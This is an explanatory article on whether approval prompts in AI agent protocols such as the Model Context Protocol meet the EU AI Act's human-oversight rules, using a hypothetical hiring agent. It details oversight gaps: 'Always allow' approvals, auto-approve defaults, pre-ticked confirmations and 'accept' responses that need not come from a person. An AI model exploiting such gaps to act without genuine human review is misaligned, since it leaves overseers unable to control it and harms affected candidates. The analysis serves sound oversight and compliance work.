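# Whether approval prompts in AI agent protocols can satisfy legal requirements for human oversight

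## How an agent asks for approval, and what the law asks of the person who answers

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out by calling external tools. Each tool call is a request to an outside program, for instance to send an email or change a database record. People use agents through an application, called the host, such as a chat window or a code editor. The host runs the agent and can hold a tool call until a person approves or denies it. The point in the software where a call can wait is a confirmation hook, and the message and buttons the person sees are an approval prompt.

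Some laws require a person to take part in certain decisions that software prepares or makes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. High-risk systems are those in categories subject to the Act's strictest requirements for permitted uses, such as software that filters job applications.

The legal weight of a person's approval depends on what they could see and do when they clicked "allow", and on what each law requires of them. An approval prompt looks like an easy way to comply because the person sees the action on screen and allows it before it happens.

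### A recruiter and a rejected candidate

Take an imaginary recruitment firm with 240 applications for one post. The firm uses an agent that reads the CVs, compares them with the job description and records the outcome in the firm's applicant database. When the agent finds a candidate unsuitable, it calls a tool that sets the candidate's status to "rejected". Stripped of its technical metadata, the call looks like this:

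```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "set_candidate_status",
    "arguments": {
      "candidate_id": "C-0417",
      "vacancy_id": "V-88",
      "status": "rejected"
    }
  }
}
```

Before the agent calls a tool, a recruiter sees a prompt with the buttons "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". The prompt names the tool and the database behind it and lists the three values in the call, which is much better than only "Allow this action?".

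The prompt still leaves out most of what a recruiter would want to know. It doesn't show the CV, the job description, or the agent's reason for the rejection. It also doesn't show how the other 239 applicants fared, or whether the database emails the candidate as soon as the status changes. The recruiter has to leave the prompt to find any of this out.

No technical limit forces the prompt to be this thin. The tool's developer could add a compulsory "reason" field to the inputs, in which case the model would have to write a reason and the host could display it. (Whether the written reason would match whatever actually drove the model's choice is another matter.)

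### One tool call, step by step

The sample call follows the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The details below come from the version dated 28 July 2026.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host contains the agent and the user's conversation with it. It also contains one or more clients, each of which connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools, and in this case it provides access to the firm's applicant database. The host enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions.

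With those parts in place, and following the message sequence on the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page, the rejection of candidate C-0417 goes like this:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` message. The server returns the name of each tool, a description of it and a schema of the inputs it expects.
2. The model receives this list along with the recruiter's instructions, selects `set_candidate_status` and fills in the arguments. Tools in the protocol are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use a tool without the user naming it.
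3. The host may show an approval prompt, and the recruiter clicks one of the buttons.
4. If the recruiter allows the call, the client sends the `tools/call` message to the server. If the recruiter denies it, nothing leaves the host and the server has no trace of the attempt.
5. The server changes the record and returns a result. The client passes the result to the model, and the agent moves on to the next CV.

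The recruiter appears only in step 3, which happens entirely inside the host. The specification's diagram of a tool call shows the model, the client and the server, but no user. The standard `tools/call` message carries the tool's name, the arguments and some metadata about the protocol version and the client, but it has no field for a person's approval.

The database server receives the same message whether the recruiter spent ten minutes on the CV, clicked without reading, or never saw a prompt. The server has no way to distinguish these cases, because the protocol is designed to keep the full conversation away from servers. Anyone who later needs to show that a person approved the rejection will have to find the evidence in the host's records.

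### What the specification asks of the host

Approval happens in the host, so the protocol's text on it is guidance for host developers. According to the Model Context Protocol's page on tools, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a tool call. Applications SHOULD also make clear which tools the model has, visibly indicate when it uses one, and present confirmation prompts.

A list of security measures further down the page covers the same subject more narrowly. Clients SHOULD prompt for confirmation on "sensitive operations" and SHOULD show the tool's inputs to the user before the call goes to the server. The page doesn't define a sensitive operation. A security engineer worried about stolen passwords might not count a status change in an applicant database as sensitive, although the applicant would.

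The page recommends showing the inputs to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", meaning data leaking out through a tool call. A prompt can serve that purpose and still leave the recruiter with no idea whether C-0417 deserved the rejection. The protocol also does not mandate any specific user interaction model, so developers can choose what form the interaction takes.

"SHOULD" is capitalised because it is one of a small set of words with fixed meanings in internet standards. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement. "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. "MAY" marks something optional.

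Two hosts can therefore both conform to the specification even if one asks the recruiter about every candidate the agent proposes to reject and the other only sends a summary at the end of the day, because its developer decided that would work better. Under Bradner's definition, that developer must think the choice through, but the protocol doesn't require anyone to record the reasoning or show it to anyone else.

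The soft wording has an ordinary engineering reason. Bradner advised standards writers to use imperatives such as "MUST" sparingly, and not to impose a method on implementers where programs can work together without it. A client and a server can exchange `tools/call` messages with nobody watching. But Bradner also allowed imperatives for limiting behaviour that could cause harm, and the protocol's maintainers use "MUST" for safety elsewhere on the same page. For example, servers MUST validate all tool inputs, and clients MUST treat annotations describing a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers could have used "MUST" for human approval as well, but chose not to.

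However, one sentence on the Model Context Protocol's overview page, as it stood in June 2026, shortly before the July version came out, required that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Read in its ordinary sense, that rules out a host that never asks. The principles in the Model Context Protocol (2025) release of November 2025 also use a lower-case "must" for user consent, so the wording isn't a slip in a late draft.

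It is unclear how much weight a lower-case "must" carries, because the overview page limits the defined meanings to words in capitals. That convention comes from *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), which adds that uncapitalised words keep their normal English meaning and that a text can be normative without any of the key words. Someone who wanted to hold a host's developer to the sentence could therefore argue that it is binding. The counterargument is that, a few lines later, the page states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, and then uses only "SHOULD" for building consent flows into applications.

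The recommendation on the tools page looks like the safer guide to what conformance requires. Even on the strict reading, the sentence about consent does not specify how often a host must ask. A user who chose "Always allow" on the first day has arguably consented before every later call.

### When the server asks

A call can stop at the server as well as at the host. Under the July 2026 version, a server can interrupt a call to ask the user a question. Servers previously did this by sending the client a separate request while handling the call. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* page lists the replacement, a result of the type `input_required`.

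The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) page describes how a server asks for approval. In the recruitment case, the client sends the call to reject C-0417. The database server returns an `input_required` result containing a question, such as "Reject candidate C-0417 for vacancy V-88?", which ends the original request. The host displays the question, the recruiter answers, and the client sends the whole call again under a new identifier with the answer attached. The server changes the record only after it receives this second call.

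Model Context Protocol's *input_required*, a code sample in the official TypeScript software development kit, uses the pattern for this kind of check. A deployment tool returns a question asking whether to deploy to the named environment, and proceeds only if the answer is a confirmation.

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) page sets hard requirements for elicitation, meaning a server's request for information from the user. Clients MUST make clear which server is making the request, provide clear decline and cancel options, and let the user review and change the answers on a form before sending it. The protocol also separates three responses. "Accept" means that the user explicitly approved, "decline" that the user explicitly refused, and "cancel" that the user closed the dialog without choosing. Under this scheme, a recruiter who presses Escape to get back to an email has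 cancelled the request without making a decision about the candidate.

The server also receives the answer, which it doesn't in an ordinary call. The specification recommends further protection for a token that the server can attach to its question and that the client must send back unchanged. The server SHOULD record in the token which user the question was for, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request, and SHOULD check each of them when the token returns. With those checks in place, a token issued for the question about C-0417 can't be used with a request to reject somebody else.

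All the same, a server-side question falls well short of guaranteeing that a person looked:

- Servers MAY use the mechanism, so it exists only where a tool's developer has built it in.
- Hosts need not support it. A server MUST NOT send such a question to a client that hasn't declared support for elicitation.
- The Model Context Protocol's description of the flow has the client gathering the answer "from the user or other sources". An "accept" in the returned message doesn't prove that a human being produced it.
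- Forms can carry default values, and clients that support defaults SHOULD fill them in beforehand. A server could thus send a confirmation box that is already ticked.

The question also contains only what the server's developer could put into it. The applicant database holds the candidate's number and status but can't access the agent's reasoning, so by itself it can't add why the agent chose rejection, which is the information the recruiter most lacks.

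### A permission request as a message, and the "always" button

The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard that links coding agents to the editors people use them in, handles permission more formally. In this protocol the agent is a program of its own and "client" means the editor. Under the Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* page, an agent MAY ask for permission before a tool call by sending the editor a `session/request_permission` message. The message identifies the tool call and lists the options for the user. The protocol defines four kinds:

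- `allow_once`: allow this operation only this time
- `allow_always`: allow it and remember the choice
- `reject_once`: reject it only this time
- `reject_always`: reject it and remember the choice

The editor sends the agent the identifier of the option the user chose, or "cancelled" if the user has stopped the agent's current work. This exchange has a fixed form that either program can log, whereas an ordinary approval in the Model Context Protocol happens privately inside the host.

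The log would not, however, distinguish an automatic "allow once" from one that a person had considered. Editors MAY allow or reject requests automatically according to the user's settings, and the standard response holds only the outcome and the chosen option. Some software does not log the request at all by default. Rivet's *Approvals*, in the documentation for AgentOS, a system for running agents, describes a default policy named `allow_all`, under which the system resolves every permission request automatically and neither emits nor stores a record of it. A developer who wants a person to answer has to switch the policy to "ask".

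The protocol also sets few requirements for what the person sees. The version 2 text of the Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* page adds a required title to the prompt, along with an optional description and optional structured details of the operation. The prompt must offer at least one option, but none has to be a refusal. One example on the page, a request to run a test suite, offers only "Allow once".

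`allow_always` is the protocol's name for a standing approval, a choice or rule that lets later calls through without asking. Hosts offer it because an agent that stops at every step is tiresome to work with. Its scope is unclear because the definition covers "this operation" and the page doesn't specify how much counts as the same operation.

Suppose the recruiter clicks "Always allow" at the third rejection. If the approval covers only that exact call, the next candidate will trigger a new prompt, because they have a different number. To be useful, the approval has to cover more than that, and in the recruitment example it covers the whole tool. Every later rejection then goes through without a prompt. So does every other change `set_candidate_status` can make, presumably including moving people to "interview" or "hired", even though the recruiter was looking at one rejection when they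 clicked.

The code editor Cursor gives its users the same three buttons as the recruiter. In the forum post *ACP*, a Cursor user pointed out that its permission requests offer allow once, allow always and reject once, but omit the standard's fourth option, reject always. Someone can therefore approve a tool permanently with one click but has to refuse an unwanted tool every time, which the user called tedious in long sessions. How people behave at such prompts is an empirical question, addressed by research on automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions) and approval fatigue (the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts).

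### Whom the law addresses, and what it asks

Protocols allot tasks to programs. The law puts duties on people and companies, and its categories don't line up with "host", "client" and "server".

Under the AI Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. In the example, the software company that sells the screening agent under its brand is the provider and the recruitment firm is the deployer. If the firm had built the agent for its own use and put it into service under its own name, it would be both. The model, the host and the database server may each come from another company, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what.

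The overseer is the natural person to whom the deployer has assigned human oversight. The AI Act requires the deployer to choose someone with the competence, training and authority for the job. The recruiter at the screen may not be that person, because the protocols have no concept of an overseer. Their "user" is whoever is operating the host: a senior recruiter, a temp in their first week, or someone using a colleague's session.

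Several legal tests then apply to the recruiter's click, and it could pass one and fail another. Article 14's standard is effective oversight, which concerns both how the provider built the system and what the overseer can do with it. Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems, so claims about what it will require of an approval prompt are still mostly interpretation.

The recruiter's click also matters under data protection law, which protects the candidate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision counts as solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved in it. If the recruiter approves the rejection without meaningful involvement, the law still treats it as an automated decision.

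Suppose the agent misread candidate C-0417's employment dates and the recruiter clicked "Allow once" on the rejection. The candidate has lost a chance at a job, and someone may be liable for damages. The provider will point to the click as proof that a human made the decision. The firm will answer that the prompt showed a candidate number and the word "rejected", but nothing that would have helped the recruiter catch the mistake.

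## When the AI Act requires human oversight of an agent at all

Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems, as the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Article 14*, shows. It therefore matters to the dispute over candidate C-0417 only if the screening agent is high-risk. The provider of an agent that is not high-risk can omit approval prompts without breaching Article 14.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, the existing definition of an AI system is enough to cover them. An agent therefore becomes high-risk on the same terms as other software. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

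Fuller guidance exists only in draft. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance study for companies that build agents, noted in April that the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents. In May the Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which touch on agents in places. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even then the guidelines won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

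### Two routes into the high-risk class

Product safety law is one basis for classifying an AI system as high-risk. A system qualifies if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. An agent that suggests diagnoses can qualify if it meets the definition of a medical device.

In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. Under the new wording, software that only assists users or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

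A system can also be high-risk by this route without Article 14 applying to it directly. For products in Section B of Annex I, the Act applies only a handful of provisions, which don't include Article 14. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus moved machinery into Section B. An agent that works as a safety component in a factory machine therefore falls mainly under machinery law.

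The relevant route for the recruiter is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. It covers a system in one of these areas only if the system's specific use is listed. Point 4(a) covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A sales presentation that shows an agent ranking applicants is therefore evidence of intended purpose, just as the manual is. The provider has to assess whether the system is high-risk before it goes on the market, so an agent can be high-risk before anybody has used it.

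### Recruitment agents and coding agents

Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories and match each with the laws it is likely to trigger. On high-risk status, their classification comes to this:

| Agent | Typical actions | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejection emails | Yes, under Annex III |
| Coding | Writes and tests code, commits it, deploys it for testing | Not normally |
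| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | If it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Finance and accounting | Processes invoices, triggers payments | If it assesses creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Drafts messages, manages advertising | Not normally |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | If it feeds into high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Diagnoses faults, restarts and patches systems | If it manages critical infrastructure |
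| Healthcare | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | Yes, as a medical device |
| Personal assistant | Manages email, books travel | Not normally |

Most of these agents are language models that call tools, so a recruitment agent and a coding agent could run on the same model, in the same host, with the same "Allow once" button. But the recruitment agent's provider has to meet the full set of high-risk requirements, while the coding agent's provider mostly has to follow the Act's transparency rules, plus EU cybersecurity law if the code ends up in digital products.

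The Agent Client Protocol was built for coding agents, which are usually outside Article 14 of the AI Act. A developer who approves the deletion of a production database is making a consequential decision, but the Act doesn't normally regulate how well the approval prompt prepared them to make it.

A coding agent can still fall under Annex III, depending on its use. The employment category also covers monitoring workers' performance, so it applies when a manager has the agent rate developers on the code they submit.

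### A general-purpose agent connected to the hiring database

Suppose the recruitment firm subscribes to a general-purpose assistant instead of buying a screening product, and a recruiter connects the assistant to the applicant database and tells it to reject the weak candidates. The Agentic AI Foundation, which works on open standards for agents, gives a similar example in *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*. A document summariser's use case changes once someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

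Who counts as the provider of the high-risk system depends largely on how the vendor has described the assistant. Under the European Commission's draft, a vendor that presents its product as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses is taken to intend them. In that case, the assistant was high-risk from the day it went on sale, the vendor is the provider, and the firm is a deployer. This holds even if the terms of service prohibit using the assistant for hiring, if the vendor's own website shows it sorting CVs.

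If the vendor has excluded hiring clearly in all its materials, the assistant isn't high-risk when the firm receives it. The firm changes the intended purpose by using it to reject applicants, and Article 25(1) makes the firm the provider. It then has to make sure the system meets Article 14's design requirements, even though it wrote none of the software. (The same provision catches a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk.)

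The Omnibus rewrote Article 25(2) to help companies in this position. The original vendor must cooperate with the new provider, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that made the firm a provider will therefore usually also mean that the vendor doesn't have to help it.

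The firm might fall back on Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system or tools for it. But a vendor that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider it unsettled whether a provider can avoid high-risk status through its description of an agent, or whether authorities may look at how people use it. They welcome the draft guidelines as a clarification. But the draft focuses on the provider's materials, so it gives no clear answer when a provider has a flawless written exclusion of high-risk uses but knows that many customers ignore it.

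Nannini and colleagues see two sensible options for companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms. They can restrict the intended purpose in both the contract and the software, or they can build for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. To restrict the purpose in software, the host might refuse to connect to applicant databases. That would be far more convincing than a clause in the terms of service, and it would stop the recruiter from making their employer a provider.

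### Protocol maintainers and the makers of tool servers

The company that markets the host under its own name will often be the provider of the agent, because the host contains the agent. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers don't become providers by publishing a specification. A specification doesn't infer outputs from inputs, so it isn't an AI system under the Act's definition, and writing one isn't marketing or using an agent. This follows from the definitions rather than from any ruling. The protocol's recommendation to keep a human in the loop therefore has no official standing under the Act. AAIF warns that following an open specification doesn't automatically prove compliance.

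If the tool server for the applicant database only changes records on request, it is probably not an AI system either, but the high-risk system uses it as a tool. Article 25(4) requires the server's maker to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. For example, the provider might need to know whether changing a status to "rejected" also sends the candidate an email.

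In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the amended text still exempts tools and components that their makers release to the public under a free and open-source licence. A volunteer who publishes a database connector under such a licence therefore has no duty to the provider under this paragraph, while a software company that sells one has to sign an agreement. The provider remains responsible for the whole system in both cases, and it has to find out for itself what the volunteer's connector does.

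A tool server that uses a model to score CVs, however, would itself be an AI system. Under the European Commission's draft, connected AI systems count as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision. The same applies to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't avoid Annex III by having one agent read the CVs, another score them and a third change the status.

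### Whether a click takes the agent out of the high-risk class

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with an Annex III use if the system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. A provider of a screening agent might argue that its approval prompt achieves exactly this:

1. A system that doesn't materially influence a decision can be exempt.
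2. The agent only proposes a rejection, and nothing happens until the recruiter clicks "Allow once".
3. The recruiter therefore makes the decision, and the agent only prepares it.
4. So the agent is exempt, and Article 14 doesn't apply.

If this worked, a prompt too thin to count as effective oversight could remove the duty to provide any oversight at all.

The argument's third step is the weak one, since a recruiter can have the final say and still reject C-0417 only because the agent proposed the rejection. Recital 53, in the Act's preamble, describes an exempt system as one with no impact on the substance, and so the outcome, of decision-making, "whether human or automated". That wording rules out the argument because it also covers influence on a human decision.

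The European Commission also says in its draft that human involvement doesn't affect whether a use falls under Annex III. It can help show that a system's task is, for example, only preparatory, but a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

A system also has to meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission reads narrowly. The screening agent meets none of them:

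- It could perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files or turning free text into structured data. Judging or ranking the material goes beyond that, and the agent judges whether a candidate is suitable.
- It could improve the result of a human activity that is already complete. The recruiter hasn't assessed C-0417 when the prompt appears, so there is no result to improve.
- It could detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them. This also requires a completed human assessment, and nobody may change that assessment on the strength of the system's output without a proper human review.
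- It could do preparatory work, which is the provider's best hope. The Commission accepts general background, such as references to the relevant law, but not a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. Proposing the status "rejected" for a named candidate is a specific recommendation.

Even if the agent met one of these conditions, it would still be high-risk because it profiles people. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that does this is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Judging from a CV whether someone suits a job fits that definition closely.

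The Commission applies the rule to recruiters as well. In one of its examples, a system looks for deviations from a company's past hiring decisions and in doing so evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The system might otherwise be exempt, but it stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

The argument would probably fail even if the Commission dropped its draft, since the profiling rule is in the Act itself. A provider would have a better chance of exemption if the agent did less. An agent that only copied employment dates from CVs into a table, leaving the recruiter to read and judge them, might qualify as procedural, though C-0417 could still lose the job because of a misread date. One paragraph of the draft denies the exemption to parts of an agentic system that serve a high-risk purpose, but another could be read as denying it to parts of any agentic system, so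 even this agent might not qualify.

The provider assesses for itself whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. If a national authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules, the authority can demand corrections and fine the provider.

### Private users and consumer agents

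The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who lets an agent book their holiday has no duty to assign an overseer or to watch the agent. Article 14 describes what the provider must enable overseers to do, but it doesn't require these users to appoint one.

The exclusion depends on how a person uses the agent, so some users of the same agent can be deployers while others are not. A parent who uses it to shortlist babysitters is probably acting privately, but a self-employed builder who uses it to shortlist labourers is a deployer.

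The vendor's obligations don't depend on who buys the app. If the vendor advertises it for choosing household staff, the app may well have a recruitment purpose under Annex III, and the vendor would have to meet Article 14's design requirements even if every buyer were a parent. If the vendor excludes such uses, a parent who uses the app that way has arguably changed its purpose. That could make the parent the provider of a high-risk AI system, because Article 25(1) also covers "other third parties", and the European Commission's summary of it contains no express exception for private people. This would be an odd result, and the separate guidelines on Article 25 that the Commission is preparing would be a good place to rule it out.

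Most consumer agents shop, book and manage email. These are not Annex III uses, so Article 14 sets no standard for the agents' approval prompts, even though the prompts may greatly affect the user's finances.

### When the duty begins

The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed Article 14. The article will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

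The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the trouble to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for classification guidelines, which helped to speed the Omnibus through, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

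According to Orrick's explanation of the final text, an Annex III system that goes on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. Private recruiters could therefore use a screening agent released in November 2027 for years without it ever having to meet Article 14, while a city council using the same agent would face the 2030 deadline.

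However, an agent will probably be modified before long. Vendors replace the underlying model, customers connect new tools, and some agents adapt as they run. According to Nannini and colleagues, distinguishing adaptation that the provider anticipated from substantial modification is a compliance problem particular to agents. A provider relying on the earlier release date would need to know which of its updates count as substantial modifications.

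## What "effective oversight" means in Article 14

From December 2027, the provider of a new screening agent will have to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it. The Act doesn't define that word, and no court has ruled on it because nobody has had to comply yet. The interpretations so far come from legal scholars, philosophers, software vendors and forum posters, who disagree about whether someone who approves an agent's actions one at a time is overseeing it.

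### Four things a click can express

A click on "Allow once" can express consent, authorisation, review or oversight. At an approval prompt one person may do all of these at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others:

- Consent is agreement to something that affects you or what is yours. A candidate ticks a box that lets the agent analyse a recording of her interview. She has no power over the firm's database, judges no decision and supervises nothing.
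- Authorisation is the use of a power to let an action go ahead. The firm's IT manager gives the agent write access to the applicant database. The manager isn't agreeing on their own behalf, hasn't read a single CV and won't look at the agent again.
- Review is an assessment of whether a decision is right. A senior colleague reads C-0417's CV and writes a note saying that the rejection was a mistake. The colleague can't change the candidate's status and has never seen the agent.
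- Oversight is supervision of a system while it runs, with the means to step in. A manager who follows the agent's results notices that it has started rejecting almost everyone with a career break, and suspends it. She hasn't approved any of its calls or assessed any of the candidates.

When a recruiter clicks "Allow once" to let an AI agent reject a candidate, the click authorises the rejection if the firm has given the recruiter the power to reject people. The Model Context Protocol's documentation uses the word "consent", but nobody asks the candidate, who has the most to lose. The click is also a review if the recruiter has read the CV, though a record of the click won't show whether they did.

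Nannini and colleagues similarly distinguish permission, which means blocking disallowed actions, from authority, which means the right person exercises informed judgment over a consequential action before it happens. Authority in this sense combines authorisation with review. They argue that Article 14 requires the form of oversight to vary from case to case, and that no existing software for controlling agents at runtime can vary it in this way.

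### The article, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This requirement applies to oversight of the system, and a tool call is only one event in its operation.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper in formal legal theory, reads Article 14 as requiring a human who is able to override the system, not merely present. On this reading, having a recruiter respond to approval prompts is little evidence of effective oversight until we know whether the recruiter could override the system.

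*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a study of human oversight and fairness under the Act, reads "in use" together with Article 9, which calls for a "continuous iterative" process of risk management, and concludes that oversight should run from first use until shutdown. An approval prompt, by contrast, is on screen for only a few seconds at a time. The study also notes that the Act doesn't specify what the overseer should oversee, how long they should have, or what should trigger a closer look. A provider therefore can't deduce from the text that a prompt must appear for each rejection, or that the recruiter must get five minutes to answer it.

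Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a recruitment agent, the main risk is probably discrimination, which an approval prompt designed to stop data leaks may do nothing to reduce. Approving prompts without reading them is arguably foreseeable misuse by a recruiter, in which case the provider has to plan for it.

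Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The approval prompt is a built-in measure, while an instruction to open the CV before answering the prompt is a measure for the deployer.

Scholars disagree about how firmly the deployer is bound to carry out its share of oversight. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a philosophical paper by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), describes overseeing agents partly through limits set in advance. Baum, Kiener and colleagues think Article 26(1), which requires deployers to take technical and organisational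 measures to follow the instructions, could oblige a deployer to set such limits. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, a provider that ships an approval prompt with little information and tells recruiters to check the CV themselves is relying on a duty that the recruiters' firm may not have.

### Five capabilities and one prompt

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do. Corrêa and colleagues sort the list into capabilities to understand and capabilities to act. For the prompt about C-0417, the comparison looks like this:

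| The overseer must be able to | What the prompt supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) understand the agent's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice of one change the agent is about to make | The agent's known weaknesses, such as trouble with dates, and the results for the other 239 applicants |
| (b) stay aware of automation bias | A pause in which to have doubts | Any sign that the agent might be wrong |
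| (c) interpret the output correctly | The proposed status, "rejected" | The job description, the agent's reason, and whether the change sends an email |
| (d) decide not to use the agent, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A "Deny" button that blocks the call | A way to choose another status, and a way to undo a rejection already approved |
| (e) intervene, or stop the agent in a safe state | A hold on one call | A way to stop the whole run, and a defined state in which to leave the 240 applications |

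A gap in the right-hand column isn't automatically a breach. Article 14 applies to the whole system, so the provider can fill the gap elsewhere in the product, with a CV viewer or a page of statistics. Article 14 also requires the capabilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes this to mean that not every item applies to every high-risk system. Still, it would be hard to argue that a person overseeing a hiring agent doesn't need to interpret or override its rejections.

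Sterz and colleagues call the list a loose collection of items without much structural consistency. They find it odd, for instance, that it includes automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. They also note that it mentions the system's output but never its input. In the case of C-0417, the mistake is in the input. Anyone can interpret "rejected", but the recruiter will discover the misread employment dates only by looking at the CV. Item (a) is a stronger basis for showing the recruiter the CV than item (c), which doesn't mention CVs, since an overseer who never sees the inputs has little chance of detecting this kind of malfunction.

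Item (e) also requires a way to stop the system. Denying one call may not be enough, because the agent can move on to the next CV. Many hosts have a separate button that halts the agent, but the article also requires that it halt in a safe state. If the recruiter halts the agent after 120 applications, the firm can resume later without harm, as long as the rejection emails were being held until the end of the run. If the database sent each email immediately, 120 people may already have received an answer from an agent that the recruiter no longer trusts.

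### "Always allow" and the particular situation

Under item (d), the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system or its output. If the recruiter has already clicked "Always allow" for the whole tool when candidate C-0417 comes up, the agent rejects the candidate without a prompt.

The provider has a decent defence. Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to decide, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use that power in each case. The recruiter was able to decide, because they could have kept clicking "Allow once" and can withdraw the standing approval at any time.

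But to decide in a particular situation, the recruiter has to know that it has arisen. Once the prompts stop, they don't know when the agent has reached candidate C-0417, and by the time they think of withdrawing the approval, the call has gone through. They can still switch the agent off, but that isn't the same as being able to decide about this candidate. A standing approval therefore seems to remove that capability for every call it covers, unless some other measure restores it. For example, the host could hold the rejections until the evening and show the recruiter the list.

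How much this matters depends on what the approval covers. A standing approval to read CVs leaves every decision about candidates to the recruiter, but one for `set_candidate_status` lets the agent make all of those decisions without asking. The provider is also supposed to give these oversight capabilities to whoever the firm assigned as overseer, but the button may let anyone at the screen give them up.

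### Denying a call and reversing it

"Deny" can only stop a call that hasn't happened yet. If the recruiter approves the rejection on Monday and C-0417 writes on Tuesday to point out the misread dates, the prompt is gone and the firm needs a way to reverse the rejection.

Whether it is useful to disregard, override or reverse an output depends on when the mistake is discovered. An overseer who can only act beforehand has no power over mistakes discovered later. A provider could argue that a button for disregarding the agent's proposals is enough, because the text reads "disregard, override *or* reverse". The grammar allows that reading, but the timing of mistakes and the words "in any particular situation" both weigh against it.

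Reversal can be easy, partial or impossible. The recruiter can probably set C-0417's status back to "under review" by hand. They can't unsend the email, and if the client has since hired someone else, resetting the status won't bring back the chance of a job. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions.

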